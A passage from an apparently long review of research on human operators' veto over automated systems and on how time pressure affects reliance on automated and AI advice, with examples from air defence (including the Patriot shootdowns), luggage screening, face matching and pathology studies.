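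An operator may also object in a way that the machine does not recognise. In 1994, the copilot of an Airbus A300 landing at Nagoya accidentally switched on the mode for abandoning a landing. The crew tried to continue their descent with the flight controls while the autopilot trimmed the aircraft to climb. Their resistance did not work as a veto because, as Olson explains, the autopilot's design at that time did not let pilots override it by pushing against it. The aircraft pitched up, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people.

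### Which experiments varied authority, time or both?

The table sorts the main experiments by whether the researchers varied the operator's authority, the time available, or both. Experiments that varied authority compared a veto with approval or with manual control.

| Experiment | Operator's authority | Time available | What varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cummings and Mitchell | Veto or firing by hand | Up to 30 seconds to veto | Authority, but without an approval condition |
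| Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) | No aid, approval or veto | Not varied | Authority |
| Ruff and colleagues (2004), first experiment | Approval or veto | 40 seconds to veto for images, 15 for routes | Authority |
| Ruff and colleagues (2004), second experiment | Approval or veto | 40 or 15 seconds for images, 15 or 10 for routes | Both |
| Olson and Sarter (2001) | Approval only | Higher or lower time pressure | Time |
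| Ruff and Calhoun, routing experiments | Different levels of automation, with no direct test of approval against a veto | Not varied | Neither |

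## What do air-defence studies show about operators who can override the machine?

Air-defence operators have to check a computer's label for each aircraft before it comes within range of their missiles. In a 1985 simulation for the US Army, people who could override the computer's labels did better than the computer would have done alone, because they had learned to use a clue that it ignored. They did worse when more aircraft were approaching, but so did people who had no labels, and the time available for each aircraft stayed the same. The best-known real case is the Patriot missile system, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. Its operators reportedly had ten seconds to veto a launch, but that figure is poorly documented and the accidents had several other possible causes.

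### Telling friend from foe

*Human and Computer Task Allocation in Air Defense Systems* (Chinnis, Cohen and Bresnick, 1985) describes how crews of the Improved Hawk, an older American missile system, identified aircraft largely by hand. A crew could send a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft were equipped to answer, or compare an aircraft's track with flight plans and the corridors set aside for friendly traffic. It could also watch for hostile behaviour, such as dropping metal strips to confuse the radar. Headquarters might have more information, but the Army expected to lose contact with its missile crews often in a war.

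These clues are often missing or contradictory. An aircraft that does not answer the signal, flies outside the safe corridor and approaches very fast is probably hostile. If another aircraft flies just as fast and does not answer, but stays inside the corridor, the crew has to use its judgement.

The Patriot's computer could identify aircraft automatically. It gave each clue a weight, combined them, and labelled the aircraft friendly, hostile or unknown. The officer in charge could change the weights or override a label, but Chinnis and colleagues thought he was unlikely to do so in most cases. Patriot personnel had told them that operators became bored in the fully automatic mode and lacked confidence in it. A bored operator may therefore miss a doubtful label even if he distrusts the computer.

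### A simulation in which silence let the computer fire

The researchers recruited 24 people with no air-defence experience from schools and universities in Northern Virginia. Each spent three two-hour sessions in front of two screens. One imitated a radar display, on which aircraft moved down from the top towards the participant's position. After about a minute, each aircraft crossed a line marking the missiles' range, and the system destroyed it if it was labelled hostile. The other screen listed facts about each aircraft.

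Half of the aircraft were hostile. The computer labelled each aircraft using four clues, such as whether it was in a safe corridor, and each clue was right 60% of the time. Participants could also use a fifth clue, which the computer ignored. Hostile aircraft tended to approach on the left, where the enemy had its base, and this clue was right 76% of the time. The instructions explained where the bases were, but participants had to learn from practice how reliable the clue was.

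Given these probabilities, the best possible program using four clues would identify about 65% of the aircraft correctly, and a perfect operator using all five would identify about 77%.

Everyone worked under three arrangements:

- **Manual:** Every aircraft started as unknown, and participants typed an aircraft's number to shoot it down.
- **Override:** The computer labelled every aircraft friendly or hostile, and typing an aircraft's number reversed its label.
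- **Screening:** The computer labelled an aircraft only if at least three of its four clues agreed. It showed the others as unknown, and participants decided about those as they did under the manual arrangement. They could still reverse the computer's labels.

Participants had a real veto, because the system would destroy any aircraft labelled hostile unless they intervened. They could also reverse a friendly label on an aircraft they believed was hostile.

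Participants worked under each arrangement in light traffic (about six aircraft approaching at once) and heavy traffic (about 15). They earned six cents for each aircraft they classified correctly, and the screens showed them immediately whether they had been right.

Chinnis and colleagues focused on tied aircraft, which had two clues pointing to friend and two to hostile. The computer could only guess about these aircraft, so the best choice was to follow the fifth clue. The table shows how often the final decision on tied aircraft was the best choice.

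| Traffic | Manual | Screening | Override | Computer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light (about 6 aircraft) | 74.6% | 72.2% | 71.7% | 50.0% |
| Heavy (about 15 aircraft) | 61.3% | 70.9% | 64.5% | 50.0% |

The researchers calculated the computer's score instead of measuring it. People beat that score under every arrangement, and 22 of the 24 participants did so by a margin that chance would produce less than once in a thousand times. This shows that people with a veto can use information that the automation lacks, even after the computer has given them an answer. It does not show that people are generally better than computers at identifying aircraft, because the researchers deliberately withheld the most useful clue from the computer.

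### More aircraft, but the same minute

In the heavier traffic, a new aircraft appeared every four seconds instead of every 11, so participants had much less attention to give to each one. The decision window was no shorter, because each aircraft still took about a minute to come within range. The experiment therefore varied workload, which probably caused some time pressure too. A participant could still spend 20 seconds on a difficult aircraft if she neglected others, which a ten-second window would have prevented.

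With the veto, the share of best choices fell from 71.7% to 64.5% when traffic increased (p = .026). Chinnis and colleagues ran 12 comparisons, which made it more likely that at least one would appear significant by chance, and they note that a strict correction would put this result in doubt. The practical effect was modest, at about four more misidentifications for every 100 tied aircraft, because even the best choice was wrong for 24% of them.

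The manual scores fell more, from 74.6% to 61.3%. Automation bias therefore probably does not explain most of the decline under the veto, since people also did worse when they had no labels to trust. In heavy traffic, scores under the veto and manual arrangements did not differ significantly (p = .284).

The simplest explanation is that participants did not get to every aircraft. Doing nothing about a tied aircraft would have been the best choice half of the time under any of the three arrangements. Suppose that participants with a veto handled tied aircraft as well in heavy traffic as in light traffic, but dealt with only two-thirds as many and left the rest alone. Their score would fall from 71.7% to about 64.5%, which matches the observed result. This does not prove that they ran out of time, but as in Ruff's experiment with shorter veto windows, the decline need not mean that people trusted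 the computer more.

Chinnis and colleagues did not report how often participants left a bad label in place, but the averages give a rough upper limit. About half of the computer's labels for tied aircraft were bad, meaning they contradicted the fifth clue. If participants never reversed a good label, they must have left about 57% of the bad ones in place in light traffic and 71% in heavy traffic. The true rates could be lower, because if participants sometimes reversed good labels by mistake, they must have corrected more of the bad ones to reach the same score.

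The researchers also did not report what participants looked at before they answered. The fifth clue was visible on the radar screen, so participants could check it at a glance. They could also easily learn to distrust the computer, because it was wrong about a third of the time and they saw each mistake a few seconds after they made it or let it pass.

### Telling operators where to look

Screening was the only arrangement under which heavier traffic made no difference. In heavy traffic, participants with screening made significantly better choices about tied aircraft than those under the manual arrangement (p = .005). They also did better than participants with the veto, but that difference was not quite significant (p = .074), so the experiment does not establish that screening is better than a veto.

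Still, there is good reason to expect it to be. About 35% of the aircraft had tied clues, so in heavy traffic, where a new aircraft appeared every four seconds, one that needed the participant's decision appeared about every 12 seconds. In light traffic, aircraft of all kinds appeared at almost exactly that rate. Screening thus gave participants about as much time for each decision in heavy traffic as they would have had in light traffic if they checked every aircraft.

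The override display, by contrast, did not show the computer's uncertainty. An aircraft whose clues were tied received the same kind of label as one whose four clues all agreed, although the first label was a guess and the second was right about 84% of the time. A participant who wanted to focus on the doubtful labels had to work out which ones they were.

But screening can also direct attention away from mistakes. For about 20% of aircraft, three of the four clues pointed one way and the fifth pointed the other. Following the fifth clue was the best choice, and it was right in 58% of these cases, but the computer followed the other three and did not ask for help. By the simulation's probabilities, these aircraft accounted for just over a quarter of the improvement that a perfect operator could make over the computer. The comparison of the three arrangements covered only tied aircraft, so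 it could not show whether screening made people neglect the others.

A later experiment by a team that included three of the 1985 researchers found this kind of neglect. It tested different displays for real-time expert systems, which are programs that apply rules to events as they happen. *Real-Time Expert-System Interfaces, Cognitive-Processes, and Task-Performance* (Adelman and colleagues, 1993) reports that it helped to direct operators' attention to the cases that needed it most. But with such a display, operators did worse on less critical cases that still needed their attention than when they could choose for themselves where to look.

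If a display marks a few actions as doubtful, operators with a veto may treat the rest as safe and let the computer's less obvious mistakes through. Whether the marks help overall depends on how many mistakes occur among the unmarked actions and how serious they are. An air-defence display that marked most of the ambiguous aircraft as doubtful but confidently labelled an airliner hostile could be worse than one with no marks.

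The operators in Adelman's experiment also did better with every display when they could generate rules, though by less than the researchers had expected. In principle, an operator could turn what she learns into a rule instead of correcting the same kind of error each time it appears. In the 1985 simulation, for example, a rule about aircraft approaching from the left could have saved participants from reversing many labels one by one.

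Adelman and colleagues compared displays, and their summary of the results does not mention comparing time limits. Neither experiment can therefore show how many wrong labels operators would have missed with ten seconds per aircraft instead of a minute.

### The Patriot shootdowns

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The U.S. Army had sent the batteries to intercept ballistic missiles, and it reported in *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) that they destroyed all nine Iraqi missiles they engaged.

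John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, was a technical reviewer of the 1985 simulation report. After the shootdowns, he led the Army's internal effort to make Patriot operators more vigilant, according to the introduction to his *Patriot Wars* (2017). In an earlier Army report, Hawley put the friendly-fire rate at 18% of engagements and called it unacceptable. That matches two friendly aircraft out of 11 targets, if the other nine were the Iraqi missiles.

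This rate is alarming, but it does not measure how well the operators used their veto. Measuring that requires knowing how many friendly aircraft the system wrongly selected as targets, including those the operators saved. If it selected 20 and the operators stopped 18 of the attacks, they caught 90% of its errors. If it selected only the two it destroyed, they caught none. The rate would be 18% either way, because a prevented attack does not count as an engagement.

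The nine successful interceptions also do not show whether operators checked the system's decisions, because an operator who examined each missile carefully and one who never looked at the screen would both have correctly let the system fire.

Coalition aircraft flew more than 41,000 sorties during the war, according to the Army, so Patriots shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 flights. This rate makes the system look much safer, but many of those flights may never have come near a Patriot battery, and most of the others may have had no wrong label for an operator to correct.

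### Where the ten seconds comes from

Writers on autonomous weapons often mention that the Patriot's operators had only ten seconds to veto its decisions. Cummings made the claim in her 2004 paper on time-critical decision aids and again in a 2006 article, where she attributed it to a 2003 report by the 32nd Army Air and Missile Defense Command, *Patriot Missile Defense Operations during Operation Iraqi Freedom*.

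The same sentence also claims that the displays were confusing and often incorrect and that the operators lacked training. She supports all three claims with one citation and gives no page number or quotation, so the reader cannot tell whether the ten seconds comes from the Army's report. The preceding sentence also dates the war to 2004 instead of 2003. Her two papers are not independent evidence for the ten-second figure, which is safest to treat as her description of the system.

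The report she cites is an account of the war by the command responsible for protecting US ground forces from air and missile attack, so the command was assessing its own performance. *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*, from the Arms Control Association, says the report described several operational problems but did not fully explain why Patriots had failed to engage some of the missiles that Iraq fired at Kuwait and at American forces.

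Even if ten seconds is right, Cummings does not say when the countdown began. If it began when the computer labelled an aircraft hostile, the operator had ten seconds to notice the label, check it and press a button. If the label had already been on her screen for a minute, she had 70 seconds. An experimenter who wanted to reproduce the Patriot's veto would need to know which situation was typical.

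### Several causes and no comparison

The Army's early explanations concerned training and communication more than the length of the veto window. *Operation Iraqi Freedom*, an Army information paper from September 2003 that used the 32nd Command's report as a source, concluded that problems with training and interoperability (the ability of different forces' equipment to exchange information, such as an aircraft's identity) may have contributed to the friendly-fire incidents. In its later announcement, the Army emphasised how crowded and complex the battlefield had been. Hawley's work after the accidents also dealt largely with preparing people for the job, as in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, a 2007 report he wrote with Anna Mares.

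Each of these problems would limit what an operator could do with more time. Suppose an operator has ten seconds to judge a hostile label on a friendly jet. If she cannot reach anyone who knows where the jet is, another 20 seconds would probably not help. If she was trained to believe the computer is always right, she may not use the time she already has. If the display is wrong, she may check it carefully and still agree with the computer. More time would save the jet only if she knew a check was needed and had reliable information, but could not finish checking in ten seconds.

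The causes can also reinforce one another. A poorly trained crew takes longer to interpret a confusing display, so ten seconds might be enough for an expert but far too short for a beginner. In that case, either better training or more time could have prevented the accident, so it would make little sense to ask what share of the blame belongs to the time limit.

An earlier accident shows how a display can slow an operator's check. In 1988, the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed everyone on board. Cummings explains that the crew believed the aircraft was descending towards the ship when it was actually climbing. The display did not show how fast its altitude was changing, so the crew had to compare readings taken at different times and calculate the difference in their heads, on paper or with a calculator. According to Cummings, the investigation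 found no fault in the hardware or software and blamed the complicated presentation of information.

A display that showed the aircraft climbing would have made the check almost instant, without giving the crew any more time. The *Vincennes* case also differs from the Patriot shootdowns because the ship's controllers decided to fire, rather than failing to stop a computer from firing.

After an accident, investigators can establish what an operator saw and did in the seconds before the launch, but not what she would have done with a minute. To find out, researchers could replay the same tracks to trained Patriot crews in a simulator, giving them ten seconds to decide in some trials and a minute in others. They could then repeat the trials with better training or a working connection to other units, to see whether either change made the ten-second limit safe.

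## Do shorter deadlines make people follow automated warnings and classifications more often?

Shorter deadlines sometimes make people follow automated advice more often, which can improve their performance. Psychologists have tested this with simple tasks, such as looking for a gun in an X-ray image of a bag, which let them shorten the deadline without changing anything else. In several of these experiments, people followed a computer's advice more when they had less time. If the computer was very reliable, its help made up for some or all of the accuracy they lost by hurrying. In another experiment, the deadline did not measurably change how much people relied on the advice. There is much less evidence on whether people in a hurry accept more wrong advice, which matters most for a veto.

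### Screening bags against the clock

In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, Rieger and Manzey (2020) had every participant inspect X-ray images of luggage under two time limits, 4.5 and 9 seconds per image. Participants had either no aid, a highly reliable aid, or an aid of low reliability. In one of the two experiments, they saw the aid's advice before they inspected the image. The shorter limit harmed performance with or without an aid. This fits with *Time pressure and reward value's influence on visual search performance and behavior*, which describes a loss of accuracy under time pressure as a consistent finding across many tasks.

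*The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) cites this work as a sign that time pressure may cause overreliance, and adds that participants agreed with many of the aid's incorrect recommendations. But people might accept many wrong recommendations however much time they have, so this agreement does not show that the shorter limit caused overreliance.

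Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) used a similar task in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* and also measured how much of each image people checked. Of the 45 novices in the analysis, 24 had ten seconds per image and 21 had five. Each judged 120 images alone and 120 with an aid that was right 85% of the time. Each image appeared in full for a fifth of a second and then turned grey, and participants had to uncover it piece by piece with the mouse.

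Participants given ten seconds were right 90.4% of the time, compared with 83.7% for those given five. Sensitivity, a measure of how well participants could tell bags with weapons from bags without, was also lower in the five-second group, at 1.96 compared with 2.81. The aid did not significantly change the size of these differences, so the experimenters found no evidence that people relied on it more when hurried.

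When a bag contained no weapon, people uncovered less of the image under the shorter deadline, whether or not they had the aid. They also uncovered less when they had the aid, but the shorter deadline did not make this effect significantly larger.

Seventy percent of the weapons were in the same quarter of the image. With ten seconds, participants found weapons equally well everywhere, but with five they were 4.8 percentage points more accurate when the weapon was in that quarter. Hurried checks may therefore be least useful for catching unusual mistakes.

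The shorter deadline reduced accuracy by 9.4 points on bags with a weapon and by 4.0 points on bags without one. Rieger and colleagues conclude that hurried people needed more evidence before they would report a weapon. The scoring may explain part of this difference, because an unanswered image counted as "no threat". A participant who ran out of time on a bag with a weapon therefore scored a miss, even if the aid had warned her.

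Rieger and colleagues also suggest that participants were sensible not to rely more on the aid, since they were slightly more accurate without it (88.3% against 86.3%). This is less clear for people with five seconds. The aid alone had a sensitivity of 2.59, much better than their average, though worse than the average for people with ten seconds. But its accuracy was only about one percentage point higher than that of the five-second group, so by that measure they had little to gain from relying on it more.

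### When the advice comes second

In Rieger and Manzey's other luggage experiment, people inspected the image first, then saw the aid's advice and made a final decision. This time the shorter limit harmed performance only among people without an aid. Rieger and Manzey conclude that an aid can reduce the harm of time pressure, but only if its advice follows the person's own assessment. This conclusion is a little strong, because they changed the order of the advice between two experiments instead of comparing both orders within one.

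*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) suggests how the later advice could help. In the experiment, 129 people in the United States judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Each pair stayed on the screen for two, five or ten seconds. Participants gave an answer and said how confident they were, then saw the verdict of a simulated facial-recognition system, which they knew was right 92.3% of the time, and gave a final answer. Neither answer had a time limit.

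The table shows the results. The accuracy of the first answers follows from the averages that Hua and colleagues report.

| Viewing time | First answer correct | Final answer correct | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% |
| Five seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% |
| Ten seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% |

Cutting the viewing time from ten seconds to two lowered people's accuracy by 4.8 percentage points when they judged alone, but by only 2.2 points after they had seen the system's verdict. They were also fairly selective about following the verdict. The reported counts imply that, when a correct verdict contradicted them, they gave up at least 63% of the answers they had called guesses, but less than a third of those they had called definite.

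A person who has already answered can compare her answer with the advice and consider how sure she was. If the advice comes first, she may never form a separate opinion. In the experiment that tracked people's searches, the advice came first, and people with the aid stopped searching empty bags sooner. The order of answer and advice could plausibly explain Rieger and Manzey's results, but Hua's experiment did not test this because the advice always came second. In a veto, the advice usually comes first, since the decision window opens when the computer makes its recommendation.

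Hua and colleagues report that participants changed their answers 20% more often with a two-second deadline than with a ten-second one. They describe this increase as greater reliance on the system, but they also point out that hurried participants made more mistakes and so disagreed more often with the system, which was nearly always right. Participants' first answers were wrong 15% more often with the shorter deadline, so most of the increase in changed answers could have occurred even if people were no more willing to defer to the system.

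The experimenters expected hurried people to accept more of the system's errors, but found no significant increase. After the system gave a wrong verdict, people's accuracy fell by 44% of its initial level with two seconds of viewing time, 45% with five and 31% with ten. The system made only two errors at each viewing time, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. According to Salatino and colleagues, Tatasciore and Loft did find in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* that people detected fewer of an aid's errors with 12 seconds than with 25.

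### Why people often do worse than the aid alone

In Rieger and Manzey's luggage experiments, people using the aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone. The same was true at every viewing time in the face-matching experiment.

People do better than an automated aid only if they correct more of its mistakes than they add by rejecting good advice. This is hard when the aid is rarely wrong. Hua's system gave 12 correct verdicts for every wrong one, so the harm from rejecting a small share of the correct verdicts could outweigh the benefit of correcting every wrong one. People's final answers were wrong 21% of the time, compared with 8% for the system, so they must have rejected at least one in seven of its correct verdicts.

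*Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) describes one explanation from earlier research. People sensibly need less evidence to decide that a target is present after a warning, and more after an all-clear, but they adjust too little. For example, a screener who gets a warning from a very reliable aid might still clear the bag because she cannot see a weapon, although the warning should count for more than her failure to find one.

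A later study by the same Berlin researchers found that people did worse than the aid alone even when they checked less. In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, Rieger and Manzey had people search simulated medical images for target letters, either alone or with a highly reliable aid. Participants moved the mouse over the image so that the experimenters could record their search. Time pressure reduced sensitivity when people worked without the aid. It did not reduce sensitivity when they had the aid, whether the deadline changed from image to image or stayed the same for a whole block.

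Participants searched less when they were hurried and when they had the aid. Rieger and Manzey interpret this as people following the aid without checking it thoroughly. But people who always followed the aid would have matched its sensitivity, and participants' sensitivity was always lower, so they must sometimes have overruled it, probably after seeing only part of the image. Finding nothing in half of an image is weak evidence against a reliable warning. Participants would have done better to finish the search or accept the advice.

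### When hurrying helped

If people reject too much good advice, a deadline that makes them accept more of it could improve their performance. The title of a 2008 conference paper, *Automation dependency and performance gains under time pressure*, links the two. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (Tunstall and Rice, 2013) summarises further evidence that Stephen Rice and David Keller reported in 2009. People with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone. Under time pressure, they tended to comply and did as well as the aid or better.

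Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) also varied the aid's reliability in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*. Participants looked for targets in a simulated drone task, and those under time pressure were more likely to depend on the aid. This improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable but worsened it when the aid was unreliable. They suggest that time pressure could be used to make people rely more on very good automation.

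Shortening deadlines to make operators more compliant would be risky outside the laboratory. The experimenters knew how reliable their aid was because they had chosen its errors. A designer would have to be equally sure of an aid's reliability, including in situations nobody has tested. If the aid later became less reliable, operators would have less time to notice.

People who comply with an aid under time pressure may also keep doing so when they have more time. In *Retention of a Time Pressure Heuristic in a Target Identification Task* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2010), 72 students searched for targets in two sessions with an aid that was right 95% of the time. Students who were hurried in the first session kept complying in the second, even if they had more time to overrule the aid. Those given more time performed as well as those who were still hurried. The habit did no harm with such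 an accurate aid, but lengthening a veto window might do little for operators who learned the job with a short one.

The benefit also depends on how hard the task is. Tunstall and Rice found that time pressure helped less when targets were easy to find, presumably because people could already find them without the computer. Similarly, in an earlier version of Hua and colleagues' experiment, people matched faces so well by themselves that the system had little room to help, and the effects were not significant.

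Rieger and Manzey did not find that time pressure improved overall performance in either of their luggage experiments. Rieger and colleagues (2021) suggest that their results differed from Rice's because Rice's experiments used much stronger time pressure, which may have forced people to depend on the aid, and because the 2021 aid was only moderately reliable. If the strength of the pressure matters, a moderately short deadline could be worse than a very short one, because people might still try to check the advice, run out of time, and overrule it based on what they had seen.

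### When following the aid is the better policy

Suppose an air-defence computer correctly labels 95 of every 100 aircraft as friendly or hostile. An operator working without it gets 97 right if she has thirty seconds for each aircraft, but only 80 if she has ten. If all errors are equally bad, she should trust her own judgement when she has thirty seconds and accept the computer's labels when she has ten.

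Her agreement rate should therefore rise when the window gets shorter. Her wrong-advice acceptance rate would also rise, from 3% at thirty seconds, if she and the computer err independently, to 100% at ten seconds, if she accepts every label. Yet she would misidentify 15 fewer aircraft by accepting every label than by relying on her own hurried judgement. She may do better still by overruling only the labels that are obviously wrong.

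A study of professionals gives this reasoning some support. Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020) tested 122 airport security screeners with simulated explosives-detection systems of different quality. The systems helped little when the screeners did well without them. When the screeners did worse alone, they were less confident, and the better systems helped a great deal. The benefit depended on how well people could do the task alone, which a short deadline also affects.

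Relying on an aid makes sense only if the aid is accurate enough. Liechty (2019), in *The Effect of Differing Degrees of Automation and Reliability*, showed people luggage images for between a quarter of a second and three seconds. Aids that were right 90% of the time improved their sensitivity, but aids that were right 60% of the time did not. The reliable aid also helped more when it marked where to look than when it recommended stopping or passing the bag. People who have too little time to search a whole image may still have time to check one part of it.

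### Rare but costly errors

The case for following the computer with a ten-second deadline can change if one of its errors is much worse than the others. Suppose one of the five wrong labels is on an airliner, and shooting it down would be as bad as 100 ordinary errors. The table compares four options for the operator. In the last row, she judges only the ten aircraft near civil air routes, which include the airliner but none of the computer's other errors.

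| What the operator does | Expected errors | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lets every label stand | 5 | 104 |
| Judges every aircraft herself in ten seconds | 20 | about 40 |
| Judges every aircraft herself in thirty seconds | 3 | about 6 |
| Judges only the ten aircraft near civil routes, in ten seconds each | 6 | about 26 |

With a ten-second deadline, the operator makes four times as many errors as the computer, but the expected harm is lower because she has an 80% chance of recognising the airliner. If she checks only the aircraft near civil routes, the expected harm falls further because she avoids most of the mistakes she would make on the others.

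These numbers hold only if the airliner is no harder for her to recognise than any other aircraft. It might be harder if whatever misled the computer also misleads her. If she had only a 10% chance of recognising it, judging every aircraft herself in ten seconds would lead to a loss of about 110, slightly more than letting every label stand. A designer therefore needs to know how well people catch the serious errors in particular. An average accuracy score does not show this, because it counts a missed bomb and a needless bag search as one error each.

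Rare errors also make it hard for operators to learn when to be careful. The students in Rice's study found that complying with a 95% reliable aid worked well, which was true for their task. An operator could learn the same thing from hundreds of correct labels before she sees an airliner mislabelled as hostile.

The evidence on deadlines is limited. Salatino and colleagues had 36 Belgian military cadets and officers decide whether to launch simulated drone attacks, some of which put civilians at risk. Participants had either 4 or 15 seconds to decide, and worked both with and without advice from an AI system. The researchers expected participants to rely more on the AI under time pressure, but found no significant effect of the deadline or the AI on how often they attacked. Participants felt slightly less responsible for their decisions when they had less time.

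However, the share of attacks is a poor measure of reliance, because following the AI more often could lead to more attacks in some cases and fewer in others, leaving the total unchanged. Salatino and colleagues do not report how often participants followed the AI's advice or how often that advice was wrong, so we cannot tell from their experiment whether the shorter deadline made people accept more of the AI's mistakes.

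## Does the same pattern appear when people receive advice from AI?

The same pattern appears only in part when people receive advice from AI. In one experiment, pathologists moved closer to an AI's estimates when they had ten seconds per image, but they did not switch from a correct judgement to the AI's incorrect one any more often. In two studies of online workers, a timer led some groups to accept more of the AI's mistakes. None of these experiments tested a veto, because the AI's choice never took effect when a person failed to answer.

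### Estimating tumour cells in ten seconds

Before a laboratory tests a tumour for mutations, a pathologist estimates what share of the cells in the sample are tumour cells. If the share is lower than she thinks, the test can miss a mutation, and the patient may get the wrong treatment. Counting the cells is more accurate but takes too long, so pathologists usually judge by eye.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 28 people made this estimate for 20 images. Twenty-five were pathologists, two were trainees and one was a non-physician who worked with pathology samples. Just over half had more than 15 years of experience. They judged the images alone, then judged them again two weeks later with an AI's help. Each person had a ten-second countdown for half of the images, the same half in both rounds.

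The AI was a working image-recognition model that the researchers had trained on breast cancer images. It detected tumour cells and other cells, and showed the percentage of tumour cells beside an example of each type. Pathologists could also switch on coloured dots that marked the cells it had found. The model was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. The researchers attribute these errors to differences between the image collections they had used.

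The ten-second limit was tight. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, calculated that a person would need about seven seconds just to enter an estimate. People in trial runs found seven seconds too short, so the researchers chose ten, the average time that the fastest in the trial runs had taken per image. The image and the AI's advice blurred after seven and a half seconds. Participants could still submit an estimate after the countdown ended, so the limit restricted how long they could look, and the AI's figure never became the answer by default.

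### Three papers about one experiment

*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* is one of three papers about this experiment. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) reported how often the AI overturned correct judgements. The 2026 paper explicitly extends that work. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* is about a different bias, but its 28 participants have the same mix of jobs, ages and experience as those in the 2026 paper, and its averages match those in the other 2024 paper. The three papers therefore count as one experiment, not as a finding and two replications.

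All three measure how closely people aligned with the AI, using this formula:

alignment = |final − first| ÷ (|final − first| + |final − AI|)

"First" is the person's estimate without the AI, and "final" is her estimate with it. If her first estimate was 20%, the AI's was 40% and her final estimate was 30%, then her alignment was 10 ÷ (10 + 10), or 0.5. A score of 0 means she kept her first estimate, and 1 means she adopted the AI's.

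In the 2024 papers, average alignment rose from 0.49 without the countdown to 0.55 with it (t(27) = −2.80, p < .01). In 2026, Rosbach and colleagues reported 0.48 and 0.54 (t(27) = 2.55, p = .017). They had left out the cases in which all three estimates were identical, because the formula then divides zero by zero. Judging by the sample sizes, there were 11 such cases among the 560 estimates. Based on the averages, the earlier analysis seems to have counted them as full alignment.

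### Did hurried pathologists really follow the AI more?

Some of the increase could come from a weakness in the alignment score, which counts any difference between a person's two estimates as a response to the AI, even a move away from its advice. Suppose a pathologist first answers 20%, the AI's estimate is 40%, and she ignores it. Her score is 0.14 if a second look at the image leads her to answer 16%, but 0.22 if it leads her to answer 12%, which is further from the AI's estimate.

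People's estimates probably vary more when they are in a hurry, which would raise the score even if the AI influenced them no more than before. There is some evidence that the countdown made their unaided estimates worse. Their average error rose from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points (p = .045, one-sided), but a two-sided test would give a p-value of about .09.

Rosbach and colleagues also estimated how much weight people gave to their own first estimate and to the AI's. The weight on the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 without the countdown to 0.48 with it, while the weight on their own fell from 0.57 to 0.50. The researchers report no test of whether these differences could be due to chance. This analysis has a similar problem, since a rushed first estimate is a poorer guide to what a person would think on a second look, with or without advice.

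To measure the AI's influence properly, the experimenters would have needed some pathologists to judge the images twice without its advice. They could then have subtracted the changes people make anyway when they judge an image a second time.

Still, the pathologists plausibly did lean on the AI more when hurried, though the effect was modest. Alignment rose by 0.06 with the countdown and fell by the same amount with each step up in experience band, for example from 5–10 years to 10–15.

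### Correct judgements that the AI overturned

The researchers counted harmful reversals separately, because a change in alignment does not show whether people accepted harmful advice. They used a threshold of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one common method of DNA sequencing. A reversal was harmful if a pathologist's first, unaided estimate was on the correct side of the threshold but the AI's estimate and her final estimate were both on the wrong side. For example, the true share might be 35%, her first estimate 30%, the AI's 15% and her final estimate 20%.

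Of the 560 estimates pathologists made with the AI, 38 (about 7%) were harmful reversals. Another 29 were helpful reversals, in which the AI was right and the pathologist corrected a mistake. So when pathologists switched sides to agree with the AI, they were wrong more often than right, even though the AI reduced their average error. This is possibly because they were already on the correct side for most of the images, so there were few mistakes for the AI to correct.

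The 7% is a share of all 560 estimates, including those for which the AI was right, so it understates how often the pathologists followed wrong advice. The papers do not report how many of the 20 images the AI got wrong. If it was wrong on 4, the 28 pathologists received 112 wrong recommendations and followed at least 34% of them. If it was wrong on 10, they followed at least 14%.

Some of the 38 reversals might have happened even without the AI. A pathologist who answers 27% one week and 23% two weeks later has crossed the threshold, perhaps only because the image is hard to judge. Rosbach and colleagues describe the reversals as errors that would not have occurred without the AI's guidance, a stronger claim than their design supports.

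There were 19 harmful reversals among the 280 estimates made with the countdown and 19 among the 280 made without it. With so few cases, the experiment could have missed a real effect. A rough calculation that treats every estimate as independent gives a margin of error of about four percentage points for the difference, so time pressure could have raised the true rate from 7% to 11%.

The researchers think that time pressure made these errors more severe. In the harmful reversals, the final estimate was wrong by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Alignment with the AI was also higher with the countdown, at 0.65 compared with 0.58. The researchers did not test the difference in error because the data were too few and too irregular. A standard t-test on the published averages gives a p-value of about .19, so the difference could easily be due to chance.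 The images may also have differed between the two conditions, which would affect the size of the errors because following the AI leads to larger errors on images where it is badly wrong.

Overall, the countdown did not significantly worsen pathologists' estimates when they used the AI. Their average error was 12.2 points with the countdown and 11.7 without it. Hurried pathologists with the AI had a lower average error than unhurried pathologists without the AI. However, the AI round always came second, so practice may have helped them.

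### When the AI shares the person's mistake

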